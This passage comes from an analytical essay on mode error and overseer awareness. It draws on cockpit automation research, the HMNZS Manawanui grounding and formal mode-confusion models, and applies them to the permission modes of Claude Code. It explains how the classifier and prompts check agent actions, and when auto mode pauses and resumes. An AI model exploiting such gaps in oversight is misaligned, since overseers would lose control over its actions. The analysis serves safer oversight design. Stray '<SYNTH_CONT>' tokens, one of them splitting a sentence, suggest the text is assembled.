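The claim in the other direction, *K* → *A*, seems to conflict with how memory ordinarily works. One example is the user who chose Manual mode and is now absorbed in a bug. Such cases are the norm. Pyke and West (2001), in *The Conscious-Subconscious Interface*, observe that most of our memories are subconscious most of the time, because otherwise we would experience all of them at once.

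However, someone who can answer a question may still fail to use the answer at the right moment. On his way to the fish shop, Norman could presumably have told anyone who asked that he was going to buy fish, yet he walked home. Similarly, an overseer who could name the permission mode correctly may send a risky request out of habit, without thinking of the mode. Raskin's definition concerns the moment when a gesture begins, and knowledge that the person doesn't recall at that moment does nothing to prevent an error. Raskin therefore had a practical reason to require attention, even though knowledge doesn't require it.

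Memory is also an unreliable guide to a state that can change. Pyke and West point out that people can fail to recall where they left their car keys even when they want to, and that recall depends on context as well as will. An overseer may correctly remember which mode they selected and still be wrong about the current one if a software update or the automation itself has since changed it.

People can also learn about a state through senses other than sight. A letter in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine (2009) describes older cockpits in which a small flag flipped over with a click whenever the flight mode changed. Modern cockpits lack this click, and the letter's writer argues that this wastes the pilot's hearing and sense of touch. Apart from a triple click that warns of reduced automatic landing capability, pilots now depend on noticing a visual change.

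A click works by catching the pilot's attention when the mode changes, so it doesn't show that awareness is possible without attention. Much the same is true of peripheral vision. According to Mumaw and Billman, pilots can notice a rapidly moving speed or altitude scale, or a large movement by the other pilot, without looking directly at it. They will often then turn their eyes towards it, so attention soon follows.

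The foot pedal in the vi experiment is a better candidate for awareness without attention, because its pressure lasted as long as the mode did. But participants may have briefly attended to their foot before each keystroke, so the experiment makes awareness without attention plausible for bodily cues but doesn't prove it.

### Do attention and consciousness separate?

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued over a stricter version of *K* → *A*, that a person can be conscious of something at a given moment only if they are attending to it. In *Attention and consciousness* (2007), Koch and Tsuchiya argue that the two are distinct processes and that either can occur without the other. They use "attention" to mean the deliberate selection of a place, feature or object. This is close to Raskin's locus, although his also includes ideas.

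Some of their evidence concerns attention without consciousness. A patient known as GY has blindsight, so he can respond to things in a part of his visual field where he has no conscious sight. He detects targets there faster when a cue directs his attention to the right place, even if the cue itself falls in the blind area. In people with normal vision, a word masked so that they cannot see it can speed up their response to a related word, but only if they are attending to the pair. These cases show that *A* → *K* can fail even for bare perception. They are of little use for understanding overseers, whose displays are not masked and who usually have trouble interpreting what they see.

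The evidence for consciousness without attention is closer to an overseer's situation. When experimenters flash a photograph unexpectedly for 30 milliseconds, people can report the gist of the scene. Koch and Tsuchiya consider that too short for deliberate attention to have much effect. They also rely on dual-task experiments, in which participants do a demanding task at the centre of their gaze while another image appears at the edge. Participants can say whether the image contains an animal as accurately as when that is their only task, and they can tell male faces from female ones. But they cannot tell a disc that is half red and half green from its mirror image, or a rotated L from a rotated T.

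Dehaene and colleagues hold instead that conscious perception requires attention. They call a stimulus "preconscious" if it is strong enough to become conscious but the person is not attending to it. On this view, a permission label in plain sight stays preconscious until the overseer attends to it. The dual-task experiments do not refute this, because Koch and Tsuchiya acknowledge that participants may be giving the edge of the screen a little attention. They claim only that people can be conscious of something in the "near absence" of attention.

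Inattentional blindness has been one of the main arguments for Dehaene's view, and recent work weakens it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five online experiments with about 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared to one side at the same time as the cross. 28.6% said no when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. The experimenters then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

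If some of these people knew the side and the rest guessed, about 27% of them must have known. Or all of them may have had a faint impression that slightly improved their guesses. Each person saw the line only once, so we cannot tell from the group's results which of these happened.

Nartker and colleagues explain the denials using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how readily they say that they have. They added trials with no line and asked the same question. Let *H* be the proportion who say yes when there is a line, and *F* the proportion who say yes when there isn't. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Then:

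*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The value *d*′ measures sensitivity, and it is zero if people say yes equally often with and without a line. The value *c* measures bias, and it is positive if people lean towards saying no. In the fifth experiment, *H* was 0.71 and *F* was 0.073. These correspond to *z* values of about 0.55 and −1.45, which give a *d*′ of 2.0 and a *c* of 0.45. Participants were good at detecting the line but wanted fairly strong evidence before reporting it. Some people whom earlier studies counted as blind to an object may therefore have seen something but been unwilling to say so.

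This doesn't establish that awareness occurs without attention. The line may have drawn a little attention, and choosing the right side more often than chance doesn't show that someone consciously saw the line. Nartker and colleagues suggest that inattention may degrade awareness instead of abolishing it. A degraded impression is of little use to an overseer, because someone who would pick the right permission mode from two options 64% of the time doesn't know the mode reliably enough to approve an irreversible deletion.

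### One locus of attention or several?

Experiments can also test Raskin's claim that people have at most one locus of attention. Hults and colleagues describe a study in which 73 surgeons and surgical trainees watched a video of an operation. Of these, 39 counted the movements of two instruments, while the other 34 simply watched. Only three of those counting noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of those simply watching. But about nine out of ten people in each group noticed a stray suture near the centre.

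The counting task clearly took up some, but not all, of people's attention. People who were busy counting still noticed the suture, which is a problem for a literal reading of Raskin's claim. He could reply that their attention moved from the instruments to the suture and back, and a video lasts long enough for that. Experiments that run for many seconds generally cannot distinguish divided attention from attention that switches quickly.

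The dual-task experiments are a harder test, because the second image appears so briefly that people have almost no time to switch. People can apparently do two things at once if one of them is recognising an animal or a face. Raskin partly allows for this, since he holds that all but one of a person's simultaneous activities must be automatic, and recognising an animal might count as automatic. The University of Waterloo notes rightly qualify this rule with "sort of", because it can explain any result if the only evidence that an activity is automatic is that people combined it with another. Testing the rule requires an independent measure of automaticity, such as how much practice the person has had.

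The simplicity of a visual task evidently does not determine whether people can do it without attention. Telling a rotated L from a rotated T takes less computation than finding an animal in a photograph, yet people can find the animal at the edge of vision but cannot tell the letters apart there. A permission label is probably more like the letters, since "manual mode on" and "auto mode on" are small pieces of text that differ by one word. An overseer absorbed in an agent's output therefore cannot count on taking in the label as well. Changing the colour of the entire screen might let people register the mode as part of the overall scene, but the pink screen in the vi experiment prevented only some errors.

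If attention comes in degrees, Raskin's definition needs a threshold that he did not supply. His condition treats the state as either the user's locus of attention or not. An overseer who is mostly reading code but paying some attention to the state would fall between these two cases, and the interface would fall between modal and not modal.

### Which direction holds

Whether either claim is true depends on the sense of "aware".

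| Meaning of "aware of the state" | Is attending to it now enough? | Is attending to it now necessary? |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Conscious of it at this moment | Usually, if the display is clear | Disputed, but a reasonable working assumption for small text labels |
| Able to name it when asked | No, because people misread labels | No, because people remember settings |
| Able to say what the system will do next | No, as with the pilots who misunderstood VNAV ALT | No, because people can remember this too |

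Raskin equates attention with awareness, and this is therefore most defensible if "aware" means conscious at this moment. But an overseer needs to be able to say what the system will do next, and attending to the state is neither sufficient nor necessary for that.

Attention still matters in a weaker way. Suppose the state last changed at time *c*, and the overseer knows at a later time *t* what it now is. They must have found out somehow. Leaving aside bodily cues like the pedal, they either attended to the state or its effects at some moment between *c* and *t*, or correctly expected the change. Writing *E*(*u*, *c*) for that expectation:

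*K*(*u*, *t*) → *E*(*u*, *c*) ∨ *A*(*u*, *t*′) for some *t*′ with *c* ≤ *t*′ ≤ *t*

This condition is easier to meet than Raskin's, because a glance at the label ten minutes ago is enough if nothing has changed since. It is much harder to meet when the state changes often, because each unexpected change makes the last glance out of date. The overseer can rely on expectation instead of looking only if they understand the system well. A pilot who knows that the autopilot will level off at the selected altitude doesn't have to see the label change to know that it has.

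## Supervising automation that changes its own state

Caps Lock changes only when somebody presses the key, so a typist who remembered every press would always know its state. But an autopilot can change mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. A pilot who remembers every command may still be wrong about what the autopilot is doing, and may make a serious mistake by leaving the controls alone.

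Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that the older concept of mode error does not cover automation that changes its own state. Researchers developed the concept mainly for simple devices, such as word processors, that reacted only to the user. Users of these devices made errors of commission, doing something that was wrong for the current mode. When automation carries out long sequences on its own, a supervisor can also make errors of omission by failing to step in. To avoid both kinds of error, a supervisor needs what Sarter and Woods call mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do.

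### Where changes of mode come from

The main example is the flight management system, which can fly an airliner along a programmed route from take-off to landing. Pilots can command a mode directly, but the system also makes indirect mode changes, which nobody commanded at that moment. Sensor values trigger some of these changes. For example, the system switches from climbing to holding level when the aircraft reaches its target altitude. Built-in limits trigger others. If a pilot asks for too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the system changes to another mode to keep the airspeed safe. Two pilots also share the controls, and one can change the mode without the other's agreement.

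The effect of even a direct command can depend on what the automation did earlier. Sarter and Woods describe the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, in which the aircraft entered a mode called OPEN DESCENT. In this mode, the engines go to idle and the system ignores any altitude limits the pilots have programmed. Pilots could activate it in three ways, one of which was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the previous one. The pilot did this, probably without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its earlier target, where levelling off begins. The engines went to idle, and the crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

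Raskin's definition fits this accident well. The gesture was selecting a lower altitude, the response depended on whether the aircraft was already levelling off, and the pilot was apparently not attending to that. The automation had started the levelling-off phase, but the definition applies regardless of what caused the state. Indirect changes do make it harder for the pilot to attend to the state, because no action of their own reminds them that it has changed.

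### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested how well airline pilots could keep track of such a system. Twenty volunteers each flew a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer introduced faults and recorded what each pilot did. The researchers built the scenario around problems that pilots had reported in a survey or run into during training. At quiet moments, they asked the pilot what the system would do next, or how he or she would handle a hypothetical event.

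Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots as a group did much worse on questions about how the automation would behave at particular moments.

| What the pilot had to know | Pilots who knew it, out of 20 |
| :-- | :-- |
| How to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Which two main mode labels appear during the take-off run | 5 |
| The altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
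| What the system does if the climb is too steep in vertical speed mode | 9 |
| All three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |

The hidden difficulty in the take-off question was the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. If a pilot pulls the throttles back when the aircraft is moving at less than 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting it when they described how they would stop the aircraft. The researchers then asked them whether they would do so. The question put the autothrottle at the centre of their attention, but only three of the 16 realised that they had missed something.

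Sarter and Woods conclude that 13 of the 20 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during take-off, and that another three had "inert" knowledge: they knew the facts but had not applied them. A reminder to think about the mode could help a pilot with inert knowledge, but it would do little for one who had never understood the autothrottle.

In other cases, the pilot left out a step during the flight. On 11 occasions, pilots entered new targets for the flight path but did not activate a mode that would act on them, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots communicated with the system as they would with a colleague, who would take a new altitude as a request to fly there.

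Late in the flight, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator disappeared from one of the main displays. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. Any test based on attention has to allow for cases like this, where the sign of a changed state is a missing indicator.

The counts do not measure how often pilots make these errors in real flights, because the scenario concentrated on known trouble spots and much of the evidence consists of what pilots said they would do. The study does establish that pilots can operate a system competently in ordinary conditions and still be unable to predict what it will do in unusual ones. Some had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, including one who commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

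### Two gaps in the definition

Raskin defined modality for a gesture, so his definition does not apply when a supervisor does nothing. In the eye-tracking study, for example, the pilots whose aircraft flew past the descent point did not intervene while the autopilot was in the wrong submode, so there is no gesture *g* to put into the formula *M*(*g*, *u*, *t*).

The definition also concerns only the current state. If a pilot in vertical speed mode is looking at the mode label and thinking about it, the interface is not modal for that pilot, even if the climb is too steep and the system is about to switch modes. In the simulator, 11 of the 20 pilots could not say what would happen in that situation. If the pilot is still thinking about the old mode after the switch, the interface becomes modal because the pilot is no longer attending to the current state, but by then it is too late to prevent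 the change.

Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, said that pilots most often ask three questions about it: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods add a fourth question, how the aircraft got into its current mode. Attending to the current state tells a supervisor only what the automation is doing. To decide whether to step in, the supervisor also needs to know what it will do next.

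### Counting inaction as a gesture

We could try to cover errors of omission by treating inaction as a gesture. Let *w* be leaving the controls alone for a certain length of time, and let *R*(*w*, *s*) be what the system does during that time if it starts in state *s*. The interface is then modal for waiting if *D*(*w*) is true (the result of waiting depends on the state) and the person is not attending to that state.

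This change does not affect Raskin's original examples. If a typist leaves a keyboard untouched for a minute, nothing appears on the screen whether Caps Lock is on or off, so *D*(*w*) is false and the keyboard is never modal for waiting. An airliner approaching its descent point, however, will start descending in one submode and stay level in another, so *D*(*w*) is true and the interface is modal for any pilot who is not attending to the submode.

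The repaired definition also applies to AI agents. In Claude Code, an overseer who does nothing about a proposed deletion in effect refuses it in Manual mode, but approves it when all checks are off. Someone who goes to lunch wrongly believing the session is in Manual mode can therefore make a mode error without touching the keyboard.

However, unlike a keystroke, waiting has no clear starting point at which to ask whether the overseer is attending to the state. If waiting starts again at every instant, the interface is modal unless the overseer attends to the state continuously. Almost all supervision would then count as modal, even when it is done well. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots don't need to watch the mode labels all the time, because the aircraft's behaviour changes slowly during much of a flight. If nearly every minute of a flight counts as modal, the definition can't be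 used to identify the dangerous minutes.

A more useful definition would consider attention only at the last moment when stepping in could still prevent a bad result. For the airliner, that moment comes at about the descent point. But a pilot can plan to be attending then only if they know the moment is coming. Sarter and Woods write that pilots have to predict transitions in order to "attend to the right indications at the right time". The revised definition therefore works only for someone who can already anticipate the next state, and the original definition left out anticipation.

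The result of a wait also depends on events outside the system. Pressing A produces a letter immediately, so the state of the keyboard is enough to determine the result. If an overseer leaves an agent alone for an hour, the result depends partly on the contents of the files it reads. We would have to write *R*(*w*, *s*, *e*), where *e* stands for those outside events. The longer the wait, the less an overseer can predict from the current state alone.

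A pilot may also do nothing for different reasons. One may leave the autopilot alone because they expect it to descend, while another has forgotten that a descent is due. If neither is attending to the submode, the interface is modal for both. The forgetful pilot needs a reminder, while the other remembers the descent but needs a correct expectation of what the autopilot will do. Telling these cases apart requires comparing what the person expects with what the machine will do, as formal models of mode confusion are meant to.

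Counting inaction as a gesture lets Raskin's definition cover errors of omission. The drawback is that the test then depends on what will happen over a period of time, rather than on what a person is thinking about at one instant.

### The grounding of HMNZS Manawanui

HMNZS *Manawanui*, a Royal New Zealand Navy ship, struck a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 while surveying the seabed, and sank the next day. All 75 people on board survived. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructs the final minutes using data and voices from the ship's bridge recorder.

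The ship steered with two azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push in different directions. When the ship was "in hand", the officer in charge controlled the thrusters directly. In autopilot, the system moved them to hold a set heading, and the officer could not change course with the manual controls. The crew regularly switched between hand steering and autopilot during the survey.

| Time | Event |
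| :-- | :-- |
| 18:04:10 | The ship begins a right turn in hand |
| 18:06:20 | The ship is in autopilot |
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns to a heading of 340°, towards the reef; seconds later, the data indicate that it is in hand |
| 18:13:08 | The ship is back in autopilot |
| 18:14:47 | The officer uses the thruster controls to turn right, but the ship stays on 340° |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
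| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern to stop the ship |
| 18:17:59 | The ship strikes the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengage the autopilot and regain full control |

The court inferred the changes between hand steering and autopilot from the thrusters' movements, so those times are approximate. The crew had gone back to autopilot after the earlier turn, which suggests that somebody on the bridge switched it on as usual at about 18:13. If so, the mode change was direct. The accident is closer to a typist forgetting about Caps Lock than to an aircraft changing mode by itself, and it should fit Raskin's definition.

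The relevant state was autopilot, holding a heading of 340°, and the gesture was moving the thruster controls to turn right. The officer expected the thrusters to swivel and the ship to turn east, but the thrusters kept holding the heading. The ship had turned under manual control at 18:04, so the recorder captured the response in both states, and condition *D* is clearly true.

It is harder to establish whether the crew were attending to the autopilot's state. Just after they regained control, a voice on the bridge told the captain that "it was in auto and I didn't realise". That is good evidence that the speaker had not known the state, but it doesn't establish inattention, because a person can attend to a state and still misread it. The crew's conversation is better evidence. About half a minute after the autopilot came on, the officer and the supervisor were discussing breakdown drills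 and preparing the anchors. After the failed turn, they talked about the steering, the bow thruster and going astern. An alarm on the electronic chart started sounding at 18:15:20, and nobody commented on it. In the court's timeline, nobody mentions the autopilot until 18:27:34, when someone asks about taking the ship "out of auto".

People don't say everything they are thinking, so this evidence is not conclusive. But it suggests that the crew were not thinking about the autopilot, and it is independent of what they turned out to know. If so, the interface was modal for the thruster controls in Raskin's sense.

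That explains why competent handling failed and why trying harder did not help. The officer's action would have been right if the ship had been under control, as it had been for the last two turns. The officer increased the angle of the thrusters, then the power, and then ordered them astern, but the effect of every command depended on the same unnoticed state. At 18:17:00, the thrusters were at full power and still pushing the ship ahead. At 18:15, the ship had been roughly half a nautical mile from the reef and moving at about 6 knots. At that speed, it would have reached the reef in about five minutes, but it sped up and struck in about three.

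### What the definition misses

The officer reported the loss of steering only 70 seconds after the failed turn, so the crew did compare expectation with result, as Norman describes. But they attributed the mismatch to a thruster failure and then concentrated on the machinery. Under Raskin's definition, the interface was modal both before and after the failed turn, so the definition does not capture the fact that the crew had little reason to check the autopilot beforehand and a very strong reason afterwards. Nor does it explain why they settled on the wrong diagnosis.

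A standard procedure could have saved the ship despite that diagnosis. In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the head of the navy said that a suspected thruster failure should have prompted the crew to check that the ship was under manual control. The first step in the instructions on the bridge was to switch from autopilot to manual control. Like the vi experts' habit of pressing Escape first, this step works whether or not the crew know which mode the ship is in. Raskin's definition can explain why this procedure would have worked, but not why the crew didn't follow it.

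The New Zealand Defence Force's court looked to training and supervision for that. It found that the officer held the certificate for the ship but had not completed the required courses. The supervisor had not completed all the thruster training either, and did not understand the ship well enough to supervise the officer effectively. The crew had planned an engineering-failure drill for that morning but did not hold it because the ship was too close to the reef. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) identifies twelve contributing factors besides the direct causes. Its *Charges laid in relation to the loss of HMNZS Manawanui* (2026) reports that three naval officers faced charges in the Court Martial in March 2026, including one of negligently causing the ship's loss.

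The supervisor, who was on the bridge to watch over safety while somebody else worked the controls, had the role most like that of someone overseeing an AI agent. Raskin's original definition does not cover this role, because the supervisor did not make the gesture that failed, but the repaired version does. If the ship was in hand steering, the supervisor could safely let the officer continue the turn, but if it was on autopilot, letting him continue meant heading for the reef. The result of not stepping in depended on the mode, so the interface was modal for the supervisor's inaction as well.

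Yet the supervisor suggested using the bow thruster, agreed that the officer should go astern, and called the captain to the bridge. They did not give the instruction to take the ship in hand. An overseer can therefore be busy and still make an error of omission, so counting "doing nothing" as a gesture is too crude. The gesture would have to be "not doing *x*", with a separate one for each action *x* that might be needed. To know which omissions matter, the overseer must first know what the system will do without each action.

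The court lists the ship's heading towards land as a direct cause, alongside the loss of awareness of the autopilot. It also found that the crew had not loaded a navigation plan for the survey into the ship's chart system. If the ship had been heading out to sea, the interface would have been just as modal, but the crew would have had longer to find the mistake. They disengaged the autopilot almost 13 minutes after the failed turn.

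## Defining awareness by what the overseer would predict

A rival to Raskin's definition is a test that compares what a person expects the machine to do with what it will actually do. This test can distinguish a pilot who has forgotten a descent from one who wrongly expects the autopilot to begin it, which Raskin's definition cannot do. Engineers have worked on this comparison since the 1990s, and its basic form doesn't include attention.

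### A cruise control that hides its state

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) defines a mode as a system's manner of behaviour. It attributes mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding how the system behaves in it, and predicting the effects of the next mode change. These difficulties roughly match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

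*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) uses a framework called Ofan, after a Hebrew word for a set of turning wheels. It divides the system into five modules: the environment, the person's task, the controls, the displays and the machine. Each module has its own states, and an event in one can trigger a change in another. An analyst can use the framework to find changes in the machine that the displays don't show.

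Their example is an incident that happened to Degani. On a rainy night, in traffic moving at about 40 mph, he set his car's cruise control to hold that speed. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 mph, which overrode the cruise control without disengaging it. Ten miles later, he had forgotten the cruise control was on, and he took an exit ramp that ran downhill and then up to a curve and a busy intersection. He lifted his foot to let the car slow down. When the speed fell just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control as the car sped into the intersection, which was luckily empty.

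If the cruise control was on but not engaged, the car would keep slowing down after the driver lifted their foot. If it was engaged and overridden, the car would slow only to the set speed. The switches were in the same position either way, and the car had no indicator light.

According to Andre and Degani, predicting a machine's behaviour requires an accurate model of its states and transitions, the ability to sense the events that trigger those transitions, and a way to keep track of the current state. They want the display to show the current state so that nobody has to remember it. Degani's car did not meet that requirement, because even a driver who understood the cruise control perfectly could not have worked out from the controls what lifting their foot would do.

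This interface is also modal under Raskin's definition, because the result depended on a state that Degani was not thinking about. But thinking about the state would have helped only if it had also reminded him that he had set the cruise control, since a driver could not tell this from the switches.

### Running two models side by side

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, automated the comparison. An analyst describes the machine and a plausible mental model of it, each as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. A program then runs both descriptions through every possible order of events and reports any sequence that makes them disagree. Engineers use the same technique, model checking, to find faults in computer hardware.

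Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain selected that altitude, which armed the autopilot's capture function. While this function is armed, the autopilot ends the climb at the selected altitude.

Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off. It entered a mode called ALT CAP and disarmed the capture function, whose job ALT CAP had taken over. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. Moments earlier, this would only have changed how fast the aircraft climbed, but now it took the autopilot out of ALT CAP. Because the capture function was no longer armed, nothing remained to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

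Paying attention could hardly have prevented this, because a tenth of a second is too short to read a changed label and stop a hand that is already moving. The captain's explanation was also wrong, because the capture function had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it.

Rushby's description of the machine has two variables: the pitch mode *p*, which determines how the autopilot controls the climb, and *a*, which is true when the capture function is armed. His mental model has only one variable, *m*, which is true when the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. The real autopilot will level off if the capture function is armed or if it is already in ALT CAP, so the two descriptions agree when:

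*m* ⇔ (*a* ∨ *p* = ALT CAP)

The check took 0.24 seconds and returned this sequence:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects to level off? | Do they agree? |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot sets the vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

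Trying every order of events can reveal problems that careful reading misses. Leveson and Palmer had already analysed this autopilot by hand and suggested a repair. When Rushby added the repair to his model, the check found a new disagreement. If the pilot told the autopilot to hold its current altitude, the machine disarmed the capture function, but the function stayed armed in the mental model. After further changes, the check found no disagreement in any of the seven reachable states.

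The method can also represent a forgetful pilot. Rushby added a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief about the capture function at any moment, and a light that was on exactly when the function was armed. The pilot checked the light before every action and corrected the belief to match. Rushby then required the descriptions to agree only after the pilot's own actions, and the check found no errors. Looking at an accurate display just before acting makes up for a faulty memory, which supports Raskin's focus on the moment a gesture begins.

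However, requiring agreement only after the pilot's actions misses errors of omission, as Raskin's original definition does. Suppose a pilot wrongly remembers arming the capture function and then does nothing. Because the pilot takes no action that would involve looking at the light, the aircraft climbs past its target altitude and the relaxed check detects no problem. An overseer who mostly waits needs the stricter version, in which the descriptions must agree after every event.

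### Uncertainty is not confusion

Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, argue that requiring an exact match is too strict, because someone who knows that a machine may do either of two things will not be surprised by either. Their definition therefore requires only that the safety-relevant aspects of the machine's behaviour, as the user perceives it, stay within the user's expectations.

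Let *P* be the behaviour the user perceives and *Q* the behaviour the user expects. A trace is a sequence of events that can occur. A failure is a pair (*s*, *X*), meaning that after the sequence *s*, the system may refuse to produce any of the events in the set *X*. The user is free of mode confusion if and only if:

traces(*P*) ⊆ traces(*Q*) and failures(*P*) ⊆ failures(*Q*)

The condition on traces means that the machine never does anything the user has ruled out, and the condition on failures means that it never fails to do something the user is counting on. For example, someone who dials a number expects to hear either a ringing tone or a busy tone. Either tone meets both conditions, but silence would violate the condition on failures, and the caller's own phone ringing would violate the condition on traces.

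By this definition, an overseer who thinks the classifier might or might not block a deletion is not confused about auto mode, whatever the classifier does. But an overseer who thinks the agent might do anything at all cannot be confused either, because no behaviour would contradict that expectation. Bredereke and Lankenau accept this result and treat insufficient knowledge as a separate problem. A test of awareness should not count such an overseer as aware, so it must require more than freedom from confusion.

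They identify four causes of mode confusion. The user may have incorrect knowledge of the machine, leave out something that matters for safety when simplifying that knowledge, fail to observe an event, or lose track of the current state despite knowing the rules. Looking at the state can correct only the last two.

They applied the definition to a robotic wheelchair that follows a joystick but takes over to steer around obstacles. The mental model they wrote down was that of Lankenau himself, who had driven the wheelchair extensively and seen its source code. The check still found a mistake in his mental model. He assumed that the steering always returned to straight ahead when the wheelchair stood still, but the user can turn it while the wheelchair is stationary, and its position may determine whether the wheelchair can get past a nearby object.

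They had already found another problem while writing the models. The back of the wheelchair swings outwards on a curve, so the software sometimes reacts to an obstacle behind the user's head. To the user, the wheelchair seems to change its motion for no reason. The user couldn't find the reason by watching the path ahead more carefully, so they suggest a light that comes on when the software has taken over.

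### Three modes and three gestures

The same comparison works for a coding agent. The table shows the result of each of three gestures in three of Claude Code's permission modes, assuming the user has added no special rules.

| Gesture | Manual | Auto | No checks | What the overseer must know |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Send an instruction | The program asks before most edits and commands | The classifier reviews most commands, but not ordinary edits in the project folder | Almost everything runs at once | Which mode is on |
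| Answer a prompt with "yes" | The action runs, and the program asks about the next one | The action runs, and the classifier reviews the next one | The action runs, and the next one runs unchecked | Who will review the next action |
| Do nothing | The agent waits at the first prompt | The agent continues with whatever the classifier allows | The agent continues with almost everything | Whether the agent will wait, and what will check it if not |

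How much the mode matters depends on the gesture. When the overseer approves a command, that command runs in all three modes, so the mode matters only for what happens next. When the overseer does nothing, the difference between auto mode and no checks matters only if the agent tries something that the classifier would block.

Prompts are rare outside Manual mode. In auto mode, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in the whole session, auto mode pauses and the program goes back to prompting the user. According to Anthropic, approving the action resumes auto mode.

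That last rule can leave an overseer with a false belief. Suppose the overseer assumes that once the program starts asking about commands, it will keep asking until someone changes the mode. They begin in auto mode and know it. The classifier blocks three commands in a row, and a prompt appears. The overseer reads it carefully and approves the command. They now expect a prompt for the next command too, but auto mode has resumed, and the classifier alone will decide. If they go to lunch, trusting the agent to wait, they have made an error of omission.

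The captain made a similar mistake. In both cases, the system changed its own state, and an ordinary action then had a side effect that the person didn't expect. The overseer paid close attention to the prompt but not to the state that mattered. Checking the status bar before leaving could have corrected the overseer's belief, provided the overseer understood that "auto mode on" meant the prompts had stopped.

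I have assumed this mental model, and only interviews could establish how many users share it.

 A sensible person could hold it, though, and that is enough to reveal a weakness in the design.

A correct mental model may not prevent mistakes with Claude Code's keyboard shortcuts. In plan mode, the agent proposes changes without making them. Pressing Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but if the agent has just presented a plan for approval, the same keys approve it and the agent starts editing. An overseer who knows both rules can still predict the wrong result if they press the keys just after the prompt appears, before noticing it. They can avoid this mistake by paying attention to the screen.

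### Four overseers

Suppose four overseers are about to ask an agent to tidy up a project, which will involve both edits and commands.

- **Attentive and right:** This overseer reads "auto mode on" and knows what the classifier does and doesn't review.
- **Attentive but mistaken:** This overseer reads the same label but believes that the classifier checks every edit.
- **Inattentive but right from memory:** This overseer chose Manual mode five minutes ago and is now thinking about a bug, but would correctly say that the program will ask before making changes.
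- **Right by luck:** This overseer learned Claude Code when sessions started in Manual mode, has not heard about the new default, and never looks at the label. Today, Anthropic has temporarily turned auto mode off on its servers, so the session has started in Manual mode after all.

| Overseer | Attention test | Prediction test | Combined test |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Attentive and right | Aware | Aware | Aware |
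| Attentive but mistaken | Aware | Not aware | Not aware |
| Inattentive but right from memory | Not aware | Aware | Aware, if the memory is still current |
| Right by luck | Not aware | Aware | Not aware |

The attention test wrongly counts the overseer who misunderstands auto mode as aware and the one who remembers choosing Manual as unaware. The prediction test classifies both correctly, but it also counts the lucky overseer as aware. This is a problem because the test is meant to decide whether we can rely on someone. The lucky overseer correctly predicts that the program will ask before making changes, but will make the same prediction tomorrow, when auto mode is back and the prediction is false.

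If the lucky overseer looked at the label, they would have a reason for their prediction that depends on the actual state. They would also have such a reason if they remembered deliberately choosing Manual mode and nothing had changed the mode since. Attention is therefore only one way to rule out luck.

These points suggest a combined criterion. It is a construction from the works discussed here, and none of them states it in this form. An overseer is aware of a system's state at a given moment if, for every gesture that matters then, three conditions hold:

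1. The actual result is among those the overseer considers possible.
2. The overseer's expectations are specific enough to guide the choice of what to do.
3. Those expectations rest on current evidence about the state.

Not stepping in counts as a gesture. The first condition follows Bredereke and Lankenau in allowing for uncertainty, because an overseer who is unsure whether the classifier will block a deletion can still word the request more carefully. The second excludes an overseer who thinks anything could happen, because that overseer has no basis for choosing a gesture. Evidence is current if the relevant state has not changed since the overseer obtained it, or if the overseer correctly expected any change.

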